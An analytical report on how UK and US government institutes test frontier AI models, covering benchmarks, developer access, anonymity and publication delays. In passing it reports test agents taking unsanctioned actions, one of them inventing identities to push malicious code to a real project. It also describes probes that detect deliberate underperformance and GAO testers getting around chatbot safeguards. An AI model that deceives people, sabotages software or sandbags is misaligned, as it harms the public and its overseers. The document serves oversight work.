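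Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, whose tasks use known weaknesses in browser software. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage of an attack, which is running its own code on the target, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The institutes didn't convert these scores into months, but The Last Ones allows a rough calculation. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, close to the 16 completed by Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. Kimi K3 also finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, about three months after the release of Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it. The lag on this test is therefore about five months measured by average progress and about three measured by first success.

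### Whether the US results show a trend

CAISI changed its tests too often for readers to get a reliable trend from the headline results. Its cyber benchmarks were Cybench and CVE-Bench in December 2025 and CTF-Archive-Diamond in May 2026. It added ExploitBench for GLM-5.2, then based its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint assessment, which does not explain the difference.

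The measured gap also depends on which US models are included. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, the best US model led the Chinese one by about 11 percentage points in December, 7 in May and 14 in July. The lead grew in July because CAISI added Mythos Preview to the comparison. GPT-5.5, which CAISI included both times, led by 7 points in May and 6 in July.

Item response theory partly solves this problem. CAISI combined results from 35 models and kept older benchmarks in the calculation, so the charts within each evaluation are better evidence than a comparison of headlines. In May, CAISI concluded from its chart that the best US models tended to lead the best Chinese ones by about eight months.

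Comparing that with the six months for GLM-5.2 does not establish that the lag fell, because CAISI changed its tests between May and July. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 46% and GPT-5.5 had scored 79%. Abstract reasoning had counted for a fifth of the overall score in May. GLM-5.2 might have looked further behind if CAISI had kept the test. The 2026 evaluations support the conclusion that Chinese models trailed by several months, but they do not show precisely how fast those models were catching up.

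### Objections to the US comparisons

One could object that the first evaluation mixed measurement with national promotion. When NIST published it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the "adversary" label. CAISI singled out Chinese models because President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate them and publish the results.

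The political purpose also shaped some of the tests. CAISI measured how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the US models. This result is useful to someone choosing a model, but a fair comparison of political bias would also test for narratives that favour the US government. This criticism applies less to the ability scores, because where a model was made doesn't affect whether its code works.

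When DeepSeek and Z.ai released their models, both published better results than CAISI later found. DeepSeek's tests put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months older. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding. CAISI responded that GLM-5.2 was well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a benchmark CAISI had kept private so developers could not have trained on it.

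CAISI says it chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results, which is a good answer to the charge that it picked tests the model would fail. One of its charts shows only benchmarks on which the model trailed, but the full table includes the near-ties in mathematics. The WeirdML group found that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, which also makes it less likely that CAISI's tests were unusually harsh. But outsiders can't inspect PortBench, so they have to trust a government center with an official interest in American leadership.

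To run the Chinese models properly, CAISI used their developers' recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's prompt for mathematics, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

Cost comparisons for DeepSeek V4 Pro depend heavily on which rival is chosen. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model that met its criteria for similar ability and price, and found that DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. AISI compared it with Opus 4.5 and found it about 45 times cheaper. CAISI's comparison is more useful to a customer looking for the cheapest adequate model, while AISI's shows how much the price of a former frontier ability has fallen.

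In the tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the testers switched off the US models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full abilities. The public could not use the US models in this form, so the scores overstate the advantage an ordinary user of those models would have in offensive cyber work.

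## What developers let the institutes test

The testers could switch off the filters on the US models only because the developers allowed it. The developer of a closed model decides which version a government institute may test and when testing can start. Both decisions affect what a trend report can measure.

### Five routes to a model

Anyone can test a released model through its public interface, either by typing into a chatbot or by writing a program that sends requests through an API, a connection to a model running on the developer's servers. The other main routes are early access to a checkpoint, a version with reduced safeguards, permission to fine-tune the model, and a download of its weights (parameters).

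| Route | What testers can measure | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What customers can do with the released product, including its safeguards | The developer can suspend an account, and a government can restrict access |
| Early checkpoint | Abilities and safeguards while the developer can still change them | The developer, or its government by putting pressure on it |
| Reduced safeguards | What the model can do when nothing blocks its answers | The developer |
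| Fine-tuning | What further training adds to a model or removes from it | The developer |
| Downloadable weights | Almost everything, including the model's internal activity | Nobody, once the weights are public |

The public interface is the best place to test the protections that customers meet, but dangerous abilities are hard to measure there because a tester who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model lacked the skill. Some of the most capable models also have no public interface. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, only approved partners could use it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

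Testing a version with reduced safeguards solves the problem of refusals. CAISI said in May 2026 that developers frequently gave it such models. AISI used the same approach in the July 2026 cyber tests in which agents acted against real people and organisations. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, programs that detect and block suspicious requests, and had given the agents internet access. The results show what a model might do for an attacker who had defeated its safeguards, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would do for an ordinary customer.

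Those tests also show that a developer might have reasons besides its reputation to hesitate before sharing a model. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, and those running on Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. A company that hands over a model without its usual protections can reasonably ask how the institute will contain it.

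Fine-tuning access would let an institute check whether further training can remove a model's refusals or bring out abilities that instructions alone do not. Some companies sell fine-tuning to customers, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in the trend report that fine-tuning can create weaknesses that are difficult to fix. AISI often lacks this access, which is one reason its scores may understate what models can do.

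An institute does not need a developer's cooperation to test a model whose weights have been published. CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers without asking the Chinese companies that made them. Researchers with the weights can also examine a model's internal activity. AISI has trained "probes" that search this activity for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. In small models, the probes worked well at every level of task difficulty, while monitors that read only the model's written output became less accurate on harder tasks. The probes would not work through an ordinary API, which returns only the output.

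Open-weight models trail the frontier by several months, so testing them can't show what the best closed models can do. Institutes that wait for the weights to be released also start late. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, which let them start sooner but made their testing less thorough.

### What AISI discloses about its access

In the trend report's appendix, AISI says developers grant it API access to checkpoints. It doesn't say how many models it tested before release, or which results came from checkpoints whose safeguards differed from the public version's. Readers therefore can't tell whether a given point on a chart represents a product that people could buy.

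API access also leaves the developer in control of the model. The developer can end the access and, unless the two sides have agreed otherwise, may be able to see the questions that testers send. This is awkward for an institute that relies on private questions, because the developer could train its next model on them. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

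Developers have secrets to protect, and each additional tester gives thieves another possible target. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, drew up an "Access–Risk Matrix" showing the risks of different types of access for outside testing of closed models. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, the work drew on three workshops with 39 experts and found no standard procedures for monitoring or revoking access. Some evaluators may keep their access indefinitely after they stop needing it. Better procedures could make developers more willing to offer deeper access, but they would not persuade a company that didn't want a public result.

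### What anonymity protects and what it hides

AISI names no models or companies in the trend report's charts, and the government has also been guarded about which models the institute can test. AI minister Kanishka Narayan cited "commercial and security sensitivities" in a March 2026 answer about xAI's Grok, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026).

Anonymity helps AISI keep its access, because a developer that expects a poor score to make headlines has a reason to refuse the next test. It also makes publication less dangerous, because attackers would have known which system to try first if AISI had named the one whose safeguards an expert defeated in ten minutes.

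The government has been inconsistent about disclosing which models AISI receives early. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a January question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government gave no running commentary on such matters. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. In September the Cabinet Office announced that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra early, while answering questions about a different model that AISI had not received.

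Ministers and officials have thus been more willing to name models when the news was good. If a company never appears in their statements, outsiders can't tell whether it refused testing, whether AISI chose not to test its models, or whether the government decided not to mention them.

A missing model can distort a trend line as well. As an invented example, suppose the best model in the world had a time horizon of 2 hours in January and the best in November had one of 8 hours. The horizon would have doubled twice in ten months, giving a doubling time of 5 months. Now suppose the developer of the November model refused access, and the best model AISI could test had a horizon of 5 hours. The measured growth would be 2.5 times, and the doubling time would be

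10 / log₂(2.5) ≈ 7.6 months

If one developer refused to let AISI test a model, progress would look about a third slower. Readers could spot the gap if AISI listed the models it tested, even if it kept the individual scores anonymous.

Without model names, independent researchers also can't run the public versions of the same models and compare results. They could perhaps guess some names from the release dates AISI plotted, but a guess is a weak basis for replication. Names alone would not be enough, because AISI also withholds its methods for the most dangerous tasks.

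*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for the institute, justified it partly by the need for "publicly accountable evaluations". Anonymous charts only partly meet that aim. The public can learn from them about the field as a whole, but a hospital or bank can't use them to avoid the product with weaker safeguards, and no developer has to answer for a bad result. AISI does name models in some publications on single subjects, including its posts on Mythos Preview, so anonymity is evidently not a condition of all its access.

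### The agreements and their missing terms

The US AI Safety Institute announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, by which time it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Meta is not among the five developers covered by the two announcements, though this doesn't prove that it refused.

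According to CAISI, the new agreements let it test models before and after release. They also support work in classified settings, where testers can use secret information about weapons or enemy tactics. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

CAISI's announcement does not give the terms on publication, confidentiality or withdrawal. The right to publish matters most to readers. If developers can veto publication, the published evaluations may be a flattering selection, so readers can trust the results more if developers can only correct errors and remove dangerous details. The withdrawal terms matter for trends because a developer that can leave at any time may disappear from the data.

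AISI has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes AISI's arrangements with the major developers as voluntary agreements that provide access to models before deployment, but gives no terms for publication or withdrawal.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic's terms must therefore have allowed AISI to publish quickly and use the model's real name, or at least the company did not object. Five months later, Anthropic left AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1, so either the company had no duty to provide every new model, or nobody enforced that duty.

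The US government has been no more open about its own rules. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists voluntary agreements among the center's tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order asks participating developers to provide certain models up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The threshold that determines which models qualify is classified. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that organisations from the left and right wrote to the administration asking it to release its AI security framework.

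### The case for voluntary access

Developers have voluntarily given AISI more access than its lack of legal powers might suggest. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. In July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI had early access to recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Models from these three companies appear most often in AISI's named results.

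Early access can also lead developers to change their models. The government said in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, that AISI's findings led to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment". It gave no figures, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both described fixing weaknesses that AISI found.

Cooperation can give institutes deeper access than a law could easily require. A legal order could make a company hand over a model, but it would be less effective at getting the company's engineers to explain how a safeguard works, fix a faulty connection during a two-week test or suggest where to look for problems. A company might also share less if the results could lead directly to a ban, because its lawyers would want to check everything first.

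Testing by AISI or the US center may benefit developers by revealing dangers they would have missed. When the UK government founded AISI, it argued that only governments could run evaluations related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A company can hire excellent biologists, but it can't easily learn what an intelligence agency knows about a hostile state's weapons programme.

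### The case for legal powers

Developers can refuse access under a voluntary system, and they are most tempted to do so when a launch is late or they expect a bad result. Legal powers would let an institute demand the same access from every leading developer, on terms the developers don't choose. This would make trend lines more complete and comparisons fairer. It would also remove the institute's incentive to keep developers happy, for example by softening or delaying a report.

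The UK government has become somewhat more open to compulsory testing. In October 2025, a member of Parliament asked how such testing would affect risks to the public. Narayan began his answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by explaining that AISI tested models in voluntary collaboration with developers. By July 2026, he was telling MPs that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. A House of Commons committee later asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

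A law would have to define access carefully. eWeek points out that access could cover only the underlying model or also the agent, with its tools and permissions. The law would also need to specify how access is given, because a company could technically comply by offering its public product a day early with every safeguard in place. A duty that began only at public release would miss models that a company used internally or sold to a few partners, and these may be the most capable ones.

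British law also has limited reach over foreign companies, and no major AI developer is based in the UK. Parliament could forbid the sale of untested models in Britain, but a company might respond by launching there later or not at all, which would hurt British businesses as well as the company. The US government might object too. CAISI, AISI's closest partner, is tasked with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so it could end up opposing the law that gave AISI its powers.

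### Refusals and delays since 2023

Problems with voluntary access began early. After the Bletchley summit, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, told MPs that Britain had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing", according to a UK Parliament transcript. On 28 May 2024 the House of Commons science committee reported that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models, as covered in Research Professional News' *MPs express “major concern” that institute cannot access developers’ future AI models*. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee also wanted the next government to identify any developers that had refused. Their identities matter for the early part of AISI's trend lines, which covers the same period.

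The June 2026 export restrictions on Anthropic's models showed that a developer's own government can also cut off access. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* uses the episode to argue that decisions made abroad can quickly affect the UK. On 8 July Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee's inquiry *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), said that the United States had delayed British access to particular advanced models in recent weeks. Narayan did not dispute this in his reply. But Byrne was asking about the UK's general reliance on American technology, and AISI had tested Fable before its release, so their exchange is not clear evidence that the restrictions delayed the institute's own tests.

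The clearest refusal came in September 2026, when, according to the Financial Times, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to American organisations for testing before release but declined to give it to AISI. ITPro reports that this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI later said in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

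Later that month the problem also affected a second company. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covers reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes a request, while NDTV Profit describes a policy that required White House approval. A request would have left the choice to the companies, although neither would want to defy a government that had restricted Anthropic's models only three months earlier.

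The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the policy. The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list the others, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely. When asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

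These cases only partly support the argument for legal powers. A British law might have worked against the developers that held back in 2024, provided they wanted to sell in the UK. It might also have secured access to Mythos 5.1 if the decision was Anthropic's alone. It would have been much less effective against the White House, because an American company facing conflicting demands from the two governments would probably obey its own. Diplomacy restored access in that case, and NDTV Profit reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change.

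They also weaken the argument for relying on goodwill. Narayan's July statement about access to the three leading developers was out of date within two months. An institute that tracks trends and loses access to a model for even a few weeks can miss the period when its results would have been most useful.

No American developer is publicly known to have refused to let the US center test its models. This is only weak evidence that none has, since most of the center's evaluations are private and a developer could refuse without any public record.

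### Testing without permission

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported on tests it had run without the developers' agreement or knowledge. That spring, its staff had posed as ordinary users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and asked for help planning attacks. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, all four chatbots eventually provided harmful information, and outside experts judged the results viable. Every company's safeguards intervened at some point, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account, but GAO's testers got past them.

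By testing in secret, GAO gained an advantage that AISI and the US center usually lack. A company that doesn't know about a test can't prepare for it, offer a special version or ask for changes to the terms. GAO also tested the product as customers received it. AISI could use the same method on public models, and its first published exercise in 2024 examined models that were already available.

GAO has much less evidence than a trend report does. It tested each of the four chatbots once, splitting them between two scenarios. A single success proves that the safeguards can fail, but not how often they do or which product is safest. GAO also kept the results anonymous, so readers don't know which chatbot received which scenario. Anthropic correctly objected that the different scenarios made comparisons between the models invalid.

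Anthropic also complained that GAO had no comparison group without AI. As with AISI's study of novices in the laboratory, readers therefore can't tell how much the chatbots added to what a person could have found elsewhere. This limits what the test shows about the overall danger, but it doesn't excuse the failure of the safeguards, which were supposed to stop the chatbots from giving such help even if it was available from other sources.

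One company told GAO that about a third of more than 300 prompts had received harmless answers, a third had been refused and a third had been redirected towards something safer. GAO still obtained what it wanted, possibly because answers that look harmless individually can be dangerous when combined. If so, a safeguard test that marks each answer separately would miss the problem.

Covert testing also comes too late to prevent a release. All four companies said they had improved their products since the spring, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused the prompts that had led to three answers that broke its rules. GAO could not have tested Astra in the spring, and it could have tested Mythos 5.1 only by becoming an approved partner. The public products also vary between users. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it treats paid American accounts like GAO's as less risky than free or foreign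 ones, so a tester with a different account might have faced stricter safeguards.

AISI and the US center could combine the two methods by testing a model early with the developer's help, then checking the released version from ordinary accounts. The second test would need few resources and would show whether customers received the safeguards the institute had examined.

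## How often findings appear and how quickly they age

An institute decides when to publish its results, although developers influence what it can test. The AI Security Institute wrote in its December 2025 trend report that it aimed "to publish regular editions", but didn't say how often. The factsheet the UK government issued the same day didn't include a schedule either.

No second edition appears to have come out by 2 December 2026. AISI's list of posts up to 25 November includes an announcement of the first edition but nothing similar for a second. AISI's website still carried a banner for the trend report on 2 December, but this is weak evidence because AISI could have updated the report at the same address. An annual edition would not have been late until 18 December, although AISI never said that "regular" meant annual.

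AISI has let a regular series lapse before. It published four progress reports between September 2023 and May 2024, at intervals of 53, 98 and 105 days, then switched to annual reviews, published in November 2024 and December 2025. A regular series of test results would take much more work than those updates on hiring and partnerships.

### A year of single-topic updates

After the trend report, AISI published its findings one subject at a time. Most updates concerned cyber skills, but some covered other subjects. For example, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported from AISI's pre-deployment testing that many properties that help people monitor AI agents were weakening.

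The table lists AISI's main publications that compared models over time or added a new model to an existing comparison. It also includes a study of agent tools, a subject the trend report had covered. For undated posts, the table gives the dates of the posts on either side in AISI's list.

| Date | Type | Subject | Models or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Multi-domain report | Six domains, plus open-weight models | Models released from 2022 to October 2025 |
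| 19 February to 23 March 2026 | Single topic | Token limits in cyber tests | Recent and earlier models |
| 19 February to 23 March 2026 | Single topic | Attacks on two simulated networks | Seven models |
| 23 March to 20 April 2026 | Single topic | What AI agents do | 177,000 agent tools |
| 13 April 2026 | New model | Cyber skills | Claude Mythos Preview |
| 30 April 2026 | New model | Cyber skills | GPT-5.5 |
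| 5 to 21 May 2026 | Single topic | Cyber doubling time | Leading models since late 2024 |
| 30 June to 7 July 2026 | Single topic | Computing power and measured progress | Recent models |
| 7 to 21 July 2026 | Single topic | Lag of open-weight models in cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| 23 July 2026 | New model, with CAISI | Cyber skills | Kimi K3 |
| 28 September 2026 | New model | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations | GPT-6 Astra and earlier OpenAI models |
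| 1 December 2026 | New models | Attack on a hardened network | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 2 December 2026 | Single topic | Monitoring of AI agents | Frontier models |

Nine of the twelve updates wholly or partly measure cyber skills, so AISI's public evidence has aged unevenly. In early December 2026, AISI had a cyber result that was one day old, but its latest published comparison of AI models with PhD-level biologists used models released no later than October 2025. AISI published two posts on biology on 26 October 2026, but they were about whether filtering training data makes a model safer and whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools.

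Even the cyber updates were irregular. More than four months passed between the Kimi K3 assessment in July and the next cyber capability result in the table. During that time, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations because agents had acted against real people in a test. On 1 October, AISI wrote in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work, after tightening controls on internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidering test design. The pause probably contributed to the gap, but AISI was also building a harder test during part of the year.

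### Where the time goes

A finding can age between a model's release and its testing, between testing and publication, and after publication until a newer figure appears. The table shows how much the time from a model's release to publication varied.

| Finding | Model release | Testing | Publication | Release to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's cyber skills | 7 April 2026 | Before release | 13 April 2026 | 6 days |
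| GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on a hardened network | Mid-November 2026 | 10 to 13 November | 1 December 2026 | About 2 weeks |
| Newest models in the trend report | October 2025 | Not stated | 18 December 2025 | 7 to 11 weeks |
| Lag of 2025's open-weight models | January to September 2025 | During 2025 | July 2026 | 9 to 18 months |

Early access explains the shortest delays, because AISI can finish its tests before the model's public release. According to the testing dates in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI posted its result 18 days after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI released a technical paper with the post, so it published quickly without leaving out the details.

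The older GPT-6 Astra had been on the market since September when AISI published the model's result from the same test. A model can be released before a suitable test exists, as well as after. AISI and the US security company SpecterOps took five months to build this test, and they may not have finished it when OpenAI released Astra.

The longest delay in the table came from UK AISI's choice about what to publish. By the time it published its 2025 figure for open-weight models, the figure served mainly as a comparison for newer estimates. AISI had likewise withheld most of its results from the public before the trend report.

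Some publication delays protect the public. If testers find a new way around a company's safeguards, they have good reason to wait to publish until the company has fixed it. Staff also need time to check for errors and remove details that would help an attacker. These reasons apply much less to figures such as a doubling time or a lag in months, which are almost no help in carrying out an attack.

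### How the eight-month figure aged

The eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks dates from November 2025 and became public on 18 December. AISI revised it internally to 4.7 months in February 2026 but didn't publish the new estimate until mid-May. The December figure therefore remained the latest public estimate for about five months, though it had been superseded for about three of them. AISI gave no reason for the delay.

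The replacement estimate, a doubling time of 4.7 months, was already in doubt when it appeared, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded the new trend in April. No title in AISI's list of posts up to 25 November mentions another doubling time, so by then the estimate had stood for nine months since AISI calculated it.

A planner who wanted a single number in early 2026 would probably have used 8 months, though AISI had called it an upper bound. The next table shows how far an old measurement would understate the current frontier at each speed if growth is steady.

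| Age of the measurement | Understatement if horizons double every 8 months | Understatement if they double every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 1.05 times | 1.09 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 5 months | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |

An 18-day delay hardly matters at either speed, since even the faster one adds only about 9% to a time horizon, and the uncertainty in the estimate is much larger than that. But at the faster speed, a figure in an annual report would be nearly six times too low by the time the next edition appeared. Any annual publication about cyber skills has this problem, however careful the work.

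The finding that a model has beaten an expert baseline for the first time stays true, but claims about what models cannot do may last only weeks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. A newer checkpoint completed it in results published about a month later. AISI had already warned against reading too much into the failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network and so had not really shown whether it could attack the industrial parts.

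After AISI's December 2026 results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. By that standard, the trend report's cyber chapter is too old to use for planning, though it is still useful as history.

### What readers lose when the tests change

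AISI has to replace tests that are too easy for models, but each replacement makes it harder to compare new results with old ones. An example is its newest test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that carries out sensitive commercial research. Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones and, unlike that test, has no planted route to the target. The NCSC helped to review its security design.

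AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian.

The test clearly separates Sol from the two newer models, but success rates can't show which of the newer two is better. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. Even a perfect record in 12 runs is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, at the 95% confidence level. AISI can still compare the models' speed and cost, which could keep an old test useful after its success rates reach 100%. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2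 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The next version of Zero Energy will differ from the one GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved. A router configuration error let them reach protected internal services from the start, though without passwords. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI plans to correct the error, strengthen the isolation between parts of the network, and test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Unless AISI also runs the Astra models on the new version, readers won't know whether a future model that fails it is weaker or faced a harder test.

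Realistic tests also age because real companies keep installing software updates. Zero Energy used Windows systems with updates from before September 2026, and AISI switched off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. Freezing the software would keep results comparable, but the network would slowly come to resemble one that nobody maintains. Updating it would change the difficulty in ways that are hard to measure.

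Security precautions can have a similar effect. AISI gave agents internet access in its July 2026 tests but ran Zero Energy with the internet off. The precaution was sensible, but a model that could search for information or download tools might have performed better.

AISI has done better at keeping results comparable in its narrow cyber tasks. For example, its July study of open-weight models used a reduced set of 70 tasks. Only 8 of these were at expert level, so completing one more on every attempt would raise a model's expert-level score by 12.5 percentage points. The study's result also held on the full suite, which makes the small sample less worrying.

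Scores from separate AISI posts do not necessarily form a trend line, even when the posts appear in the same month. A summary of AISI's April post on Mythos Preview put its success rate on expert-level tasks at 73%. Digital Today reports that in AISI's evaluation of 30 April, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the hardest tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. A reader who compared the 73% with the 71.4% would place GPT-5.5 slightly behind, but it was slightly ahead when AISI compared the two models directly. The differences are too small to rank the models with confidence.

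The best remedy is to run some older models on every new test, as AISI did when it included GPT-5.6 Sol in the Zero Energy results. Closed models are unreliable for this because their developers can change or withdraw them. AISI could use open-weight models as a reference, since it can keep a copy and run the same version years later. These would show whether a new version of a test was easier or harder than the old one, though not how hard it is for the best models, because open-weight models trail the frontier.

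### Annual reports and rapid posts

An annual report is better suited than a rapid post to showing progress across several fields. An institute can use one set of definitions throughout, rerun models where the tests have changed and show which abilities are advancing faster than others. It can also report when little has happened. A rapid post usually needs some news, such as a new record or an important release, so someone who reads only posts may get an exaggerated impression of progress. Some of AISI's posts cover other findings, including two in July that showed open-weight models trailed the frontier. Still, an institute that reported the same measures at fixed intervals would have less freedom to publish only when the results were interesting.

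A slower schedule also leaves more time for review, although it does not guarantee accuracy. The persuasion experiments in the trend report had appeared in the journal *Science* two weeks earlier, and a journal's reviewers can catch mistakes that an institute's own staff miss. Even so, the report's executive summary overstated some of the findings in the main text. With Zero Energy, AISI's checks before the test missed the router error, but staff disclosed it when they published the results.

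Rapid posts are more useful when readers need to act. A company could start strengthening its network days after AISI published the Zero Energy results, and would have gained little by waiting for a chart that also covered chemistry and emotional support. Posts can also describe one test in depth and name the model, although this makes them hard to combine with the trend report's charts, which keep models anonymous.

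The Zero Energy post also shows how a rapid update can include claims that its data don't fully support. AISI wrote that there was "currently no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The results are strong evidence of a large improvement between Sol and Astra, but weaker evidence of acceleration, because The Last Ones and Zero Energy have no common scale and all three models in the new test came from one company. AISI said it planned to test models from other companies.

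An institute can combine the two formats. The International AI Safety Report, for example, has issued shorter updates between its main editions. Its *Second Key Update*, published in November 2025, covered only technical safeguards and risk management. An advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD gave technical feedback on it. AISI could similarly update a few core measures every three or four months and keep the full comparison for an annual edition. This would take more work than occasional posts, because staff would have to repeat the biology and safeguards tests even when cyber news was more pressing.

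### Other national institutes

Other countries' institutes could publish findings between AISI's editions, which would be especially useful now that the US center has stopped publishing its evaluations. But their cooperation with AISI has so far produced mostly guidance and joint exercises. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national institutes, published conclusions on good evaluation practice in February 2026 and again in July, after a meeting in Seoul. These conclusions can make future tests easier to compare, but they don't measure how fast models are improving.

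In July 2025 AISI also reported on an international joint testing exercise with AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats and was meant to improve testing methods. AISI's May 2026 agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute similarly provides for cooperating on evaluation practice and sharing research findings. The assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI was closer to a capability update, but it covered one model and they labelled it preliminary.

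AISI's list of posts contains no recurring capability report from the network. The list covers only AISI's own work, so it doesn't show whether the institutes of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia or India publish such reports. The network could turn its joint exercises into a trend series by repeating the same tasks on newer models, if the participants kept the tasks private and agreed in advance to publish the results.

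## Why the United States stopped publishing its model evaluations

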